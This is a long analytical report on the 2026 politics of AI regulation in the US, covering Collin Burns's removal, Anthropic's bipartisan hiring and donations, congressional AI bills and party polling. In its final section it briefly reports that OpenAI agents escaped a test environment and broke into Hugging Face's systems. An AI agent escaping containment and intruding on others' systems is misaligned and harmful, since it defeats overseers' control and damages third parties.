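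Critics looking for a link to effective altruism had stronger evidence in Open Philanthropy's list of AI fellows for 2021, which includes a Collin Burns who was about to start a doctorate in computer science at Berkeley. The name and field match, so this is very probably the same man. The programme paid for doctoral research and was separate from the policy fellowships in Congress and the agencies. Good Ventures puts the cost at about $1.3 million over five years for that year's five fellows, an average of about $260,000 each. Open Philanthropy chose them from more than 397 applicants, partly for their interest in the long-term effects of AI.

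The grant is a documented payment from Dustin Moskovitz's grantmaker to a man who was about to run the government's AI testing, a more direct connection than most of those in Cruz's letters. It doesn't make Burns an effective altruist, since a student can accept a research grant without joining the donor's movement. No account of his removal mentions the grant. White House officials may not have known about it, or may have known and thought his ties to Anthropic were reason enough to remove him.

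Every report that gives a reason for the removal names Anthropic. Burns had also worked at OpenAI, but no report mentions a complaint about that. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because he had left OpenAI more than a year earlier, OpenAI was on good terms with the president, and a strict ethics lawyer would also have worried more about the recent employer. But industry ties in general can't have been the objection, because Trump had put David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, both from venture capital, in charge of AI policy.

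The White House was still dealing with Anthropic at the time. On 17 April, less than a week before the Daily Signal reported the change of director, Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Axios called the meeting a sign of a thaw. The National Security Agency was also using the company's Mythos Preview model. Yet officials were apparently unwilling to let a former Anthropic researcher run the office that tests the company's software. They may have been worried about a conflict of interest. They may also have disagreed among themselves, since Axios later described Bessent as more reasonable about the company than Pete Hegseth.

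Partisanship could still have played an indirect part in Burns's removal. An official who believed Trump's "radical left" label for Anthropic might have assumed that anyone who had worked there shared those politics. That assumption is unreliable for a single researcher, because the employees' donations lean Democratic overall but don't show how any one employee votes or whether he donated at all. Officials reportedly judged Anthropic's outside cybersecurity expert by party that June, but nobody is reported to have said anything similar about Burns.

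## Hiring from the Trump administration, and Republicans who back AI safeguards

By the time the White House reportedly forced out Collin Burns over his ties to Anthropic, the company already had one former Trump official on its board and another as a consultant. If critics called Anthropic a Democratic company because of who worked there, these appointments should have softened the attacks. OpenAI was soon recruiting Trump's people too.

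### Who joined, and who runs policy

Chris Liddell joined Anthropic's board on 13 February 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* (2026). He was deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House and, before that, chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors. Trump broke with the company two weeks after the appointment.

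Anthropic did not announce its work with Harrison Fields, who was deputy press secretary in Trump's White House from January to August 2025. The newsletter PunchUp revealed it in April 2026, and Anthropic then confirmed it, according to The Daily Beast. Fields said he was not on the staff and did not lobby for the company. It is unclear whether he started in 2025, as PunchUp reported, or in 2024, as Anthropic told The Daily Beast. If Anthropic's date is right, Fields was advising the company before he joined the White House, and he should say whether he stopped while he was there. Critics asked similar questions about the Biden officials who joined Anthropic.

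Anthropic also hired Sihao Huang from the administration. OpenAI hired Thomas Lind, head of policy for the national cyber director. Axios had reported in June that Lind planned to leave that job.

OpenAI's best-known recruit is Dean Ball, who helped shape the administration's early AI policies. He told Axios that he would lead a new team on policy for advanced AI and on OpenAI's internal governance (Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026)). Ball often criticises the White House, which makes him an awkward choice for anyone who wants to please it. Two weeks earlier he had called Trump's order on testing AI models a mistake.

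Meanwhile, Anthropic gave its top policy jobs to people who had served under Obama. Sarah Heck succeeded Jack Clark as head of public policy in March, less than two weeks after the break with the Pentagon. She said the company was "growing a bipartisan team in Washington", according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up D.C. presence* (2026). Her government work had little to do with AI. She oversaw programmes for entrepreneurs abroad at the National Security Council, according to her career profile, The Org's *Sarah Heck*.

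In August Anthropic named Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, its first chief global affairs officer, in charge of policy and government relations worldwide. He was a special assistant in Obama's White House, and he co-led a 2025 study that informed SB 53, the California AI safety law that Anthropic endorsed, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard. Oren Cass, a friend of his who founded the conservative think tank American Compass, predicted that Cuéllar would be "open-minded" about the Trump administration's positions.

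Cuéllar left an oversight body to work for the executives he had been overseeing, which raises a better question than his politics do. He had sat on that body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, since January. RAND's Jason Matheny once served on it too.

Anthropic's most useful Republican may be Tom Brown, a co-founder who became its main go-between in Washington in 2026. The Wall Street Journal called him a Republican, but Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand*, found only three earlier federal donations, worth $3,185 in all, to Bernie Sanders and two House candidates who ran as Democrats, one of them a favourite of wealthy effective altruists. In 2026 Brown gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC. He also gave $5,300 to Senator Marsha Blackburn's campaign for governor of Tennessee (Shultz, 2026, *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom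 Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes*). Brown may have changed his mind about politics, but he made these gifts when Anthropic needed Republican allies.

### Money for both parties

On 3 April 2026 Anthropic registered AnthroPAC, an employee-funded political committee that backs candidates of both parties who are active on AI policy. The company's quarterly lobbying spending also rose, from $180,000 in early 2024 to $1.1 million at the end of 2025. The Daily Beast attributed the increase to Trump's second term, but the $180,000 figure dates from a year before that term began.

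Another programme, from Anthropic, will brief presidential candidates of both parties "on equal terms" before the 2028 election, according to a job advertisement described in *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates* (Forlini, 2026). Bruce Freed, who runs the Center for Political Accountability, told Forlini he had never seen such a formal arrangement. He took it as an attempt to shape or stave off regulation.

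Anthropic's largest known gift to a party went to Democrats. The company gave $900,000 to California Democratic committees and a voter-turnout group days before the November 2026 election. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *Anthropic’s $900,000 California Democrats donation explained* (2026), which cites a state filing, the state party received $525,000, the turnout group $150,000 and five county parties $45,000 each. A party spokeswoman said the money would help "elect Democrats up and down the ballot" and defeat a ballot measure that Trump supported.

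This gift is better evidence for the partisan charge than Breitbart's count of donations, because the money came from Anthropic itself, not its investors. Democrats control California's legislature, so any company that wanted to influence the state's AI laws would have reason to give to them. But Anthropic can't call the gift bipartisan, and Brown's $250,000 was his own money.

Critics have been less accurate about Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards. Anthropic had barred the nonprofit from using the gift to influence federal elections, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. But in May 2026 the far-right activist Laura Loomer, in *Anthropic Cash Fueling “Get-Trump” Candidates*, said the gift was funding Democrats who wanted Trump removed from office. She named candidates whom Jobs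 and Democracy, one of the nonprofit's allied super PACs, had supported. The only transfer from the nonprofit that Transformer found in federal filings was $50,000 to its Republican super PAC, Defending Our Values.

The restriction may matter less than it seems. Under the usual reading of the tax rules, such a nonprofit must spend less than half its money on campaigns. Anthropic's $20 million for public education could therefore let the nonprofit spend more of other donors' money on campaigns.

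Anthropic's employees and its chief executive also give in their own names. By the end of March 2026, employees had made 302 federal donations worth more than $880,000, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. Donors gave over $12,500 each on average, which means there were only about 70 of them. Their donations are therefore weak evidence of what the whole staff thinks. Many of them backed Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, Democrats who favoured stricter AI rules than their rivals. In July, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported Dario Amodei's gift to a committee that campaigns for safeguards.

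### Whether the attacks changed

Trump's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 followed the company's disputes with the government more closely than its hiring. Liddell's appointment did not prevent the break in February. Relations improved in April, when the government wanted to know about the company's new Mythos model, and worsened in June, when the two sides quarreled over the model's safeguards.

On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for regulation and slower development. Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax", according to The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*. Three days later Brown spoke with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, but a defence official said the department's stance on Anthropic "has not changed".

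At the end of the month Amodei went to the White House and signed an accord in which AI companies promised to regulate themselves. Within days Trump said he liked Amodei. Brown's contacts may have helped, but Amodei had also just given Trump an accord he wanted.

Hiring Republicans may reassure some conservatives, who cite former Biden officials' moves to AI companies as evidence that Democrats control those companies. It does not answer critics on the left, who fear that the industry will gain control of the party, and it adds to the moves between government and industry that they object to. The Revolving Door Project, which monitors government appointments, has listed more than 100 former senior Biden officials who joined the AI industry. It wants the next Democratic president to keep such people out of high-level jobs, especially in AI policy.

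### Republicans in Congress

Several Republicans have supported AI safety, which they would have had good reason to avoid if the charge had persuaded them that it was a Democratic cause. On 26 June 2026 Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina objected to reports that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results. He wrote in a letter that the centre had published research on security flaws in the Chinese company DeepSeek's models so that businesses could avoid them (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He asked the White House to let CAISI continue its work and publish what it could.

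The most substantial Republican effort was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte of California wrote with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Obernolte chairs the House Republican Policy Committee, so he is not an outlier in his party. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats sponsored the draft, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

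The discussion draft would have required AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and hire licensed auditors to check on them every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft defined a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, caused by a model that helped make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or did harm without meaningful human oversight. Fines could have reached $1 million per violation per day. CAISI would have received $100 million a year, ten times its present budget.

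In exchange, states would have lost for three years the power to regulate how companies build AI models. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said she sponsored the draft for this reason, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. She argued that fifty sets of state laws would make the country fall behind China.

Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that House Democrats had signalled they would strongly oppose the draft, partly to deny Republicans a success before the midterms. Republican leaders were sceptical too, so the assumption that Democrats support safety bills and Republicans oppose them would have been a poor guide to the parties' positions on this one.

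By December Congress had three stronger proposals, but they had much less Republican support. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) judged the SAFE AI Act the toughest. The bill would put government testers inside AI companies and let CAISI limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs drafted it with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. Maloy said developers should "show they've done their homework" before wide release (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). She also liked that the bill left Utah free to set its own safeguards.

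No other Republican has formally backed any of the three bills. Obernolte co-led an earlier version of Trahan's FRONTIER Act but has not signed the new one, though she says they are still talking. The partisan charge may have put some Republicans off. But the new bills also leave stronger state laws in place, which removes Houchin's reason for supporting the June draft, and Trump had since come out against new rules. Only the Republicans' own accounts would show which of these reasons mattered.

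Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the effective altruist careers group 80,000 Hours, says the Republican senators Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn have led calls for action on AI in the Senate. He guesses that many more are quietly sympathetic, though he may be too hopeful because he wants strict rules himself.

Blackburn's own proposal is also mostly about AI issues other than catastrophic risk. Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* describes a draft with audits for political bias, protections for children online and a ban on copying people's voices or faces without consent. These measures would do little to prevent a catastrophe.

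Republican votes will still matter after the Democrats' victory in November. Wiblin counts 56 Democratic senators and at least 250 Democrats in the House. If all of them supported a bill, it would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. It would need eleven Republican senators and up to 40 House Republicans to override a veto by Trump.

### Trump's advisers and his supporters

In May 2026 Trump invited technology executives to watch him sign an order on AI testing, then postponed it while some were on their way. Under the draft, companies could have volunteered their most advanced models for government tests up to 90 days before release. David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had all called Trump to object, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). Sacks feared that a voluntary scheme would become a licence in practice,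 and that a later president could make it compulsory. Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support for the draft.

The same week, Steve Bannon was among more than 60 Trump loyalists who signed an open letter organised by Humans First, a conservative group. They went further than the draft, asking the government to test powerful models and approve them before release. Kahn also points to religious Christians who distrust AI as a false god, and to Trump supporters who worry about jobs, children and data centres.

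On 2 June Trump signed a version with a shorter review period, Executive Order 14409. Transformer credited White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and national cyber director Sean Cairncross with reviving it. Ball called it a significant loss for Sacks's side. Senior Republicans were on both sides of the argument, and Trump sided with each in turn within two weeks.

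Donors have been no more consistent. Shultz reported that Musk has given at least $276 million to help Republicans since July. Musk lobbied against voluntary testing in May, but in September he quickly endorsed Amodei's essay on slowing down. No one could have predicted his position from his donations alone.

Trump said he objected to the May draft because it might weaken America's lead over China. He could have held that view without having heard of Horizon or Open Philanthropy. Some opponents of regulation have used the partisan charge, as Nvidia did against Senator Jim Banks's chip bill, but that does not show that the charge created their opposition.

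### Polling by party

In most polls, a majority of Republican voters favour caution on AI, though the share depends on the question. The figures below come from Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, YouGov (2026), an AP-NORC poll in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), and two polls for advocacy groups. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* reported the poll for Demand Progress, a progressive group, and Kahn reported the one for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI's risks to humanity.

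| Poll | Question or choice | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China? | Majority for care | Smaller majority for care |
| Demand Progress, December 2025 | Do large technology companies have too much influence over AI policy? | 81% yes | 74% yes |
| Future of Life Institute, May 2026 | Should the government test AI models for safety before release? | Not polled | 79% in favour |
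| Economist/YouGov, May–June 2026 | Is AI advancing too quickly, at about the right pace or too slowly? | 71% too quickly | 66% too quickly |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | Is AI developing too fast, about right or too slow? | About three-quarters too fast | About half too fast |

The Fox News result is the strongest evidence, because voters had to choose between caution and the administration's own argument about China, and eight in ten chose caution. The two advocacy polls deserve less weight, because a group that wants a particular answer can choose a question that favors it.

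In the AP-NORC poll, only about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. The gap between the parties was about 25 points, compared with five points in the YouGov poll four months earlier. Trump called AI risk a hoax between the two polls, and some Republican voters may have followed him. But the pollsters worded the answer choices differently and used different samples, so the change may not be real. To settle it, one pollster would have to ask the same question before and after Trump's remark.

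Democrats and Republicans agreed more about what the government should do. Most people in both parties told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control and protecting workers were highly important. Republicans gave more weight to economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats to the environment. Few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI, which suggests that the public does not see AI as a Democratic issue. But most voters have probably never heard of the donors and fellows in this dispute, so the poll is weak evidence of whether the charge persuades people who have.

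### The Stanford Review's version

In October 2026 The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, alleged that effective altruists had planned a campaign to make the government slow AI development. Its version of the network charge implicated politicians of both parties.

Their account begins in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Staff at the leading AI companies then signed an open letter asking the government to slow automated AI research. In September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". Amodei's essay followed within days. The writers linked the letter's organisers and the incident's investigators to effective altruism, citing their jobs, grants and accounts on an online forum.

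The main events happened. The Straits Times reported Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay and the quick support for the essay from Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman. Wiblin thinks the hack and the resignation did more than anything else to win support in Congress. Other outlets have not confirmed most of the personal links. Even if those links are accurate, they show that people who worry about AI often know each other and share funders, not that anyone planned the sequence of events.

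The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he announced his resignation online, which is the closest thing to evidence of planning. He must have spoken to the newspaper beforehand, but people who resign in public often do. He also accused Anthropic by name, which would be odd in a campaign run for the company's benefit.

The writers' claims about money need correcting too. They described Anthropic as the main funder, through Public First, of the Jobs and Democracy super PAC, although the company had barred the use of its gift in federal elections. They also wrote that Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had accepted donations from Anthropic, which ranked first among Obernolte's contributors and second among Lieu's. Federal law bars companies from giving to candidates, so those rankings presumably count gifts from employees or AnthroPAC.

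Both men introduced AI bills on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the hack. Lieu said he was responding to it. Obernolte had published his draft with Trahan seven weeks earlier, and in 2024 he had asked for more money for the government's AI Safety Institute, so his interest in the subject predates the hack.
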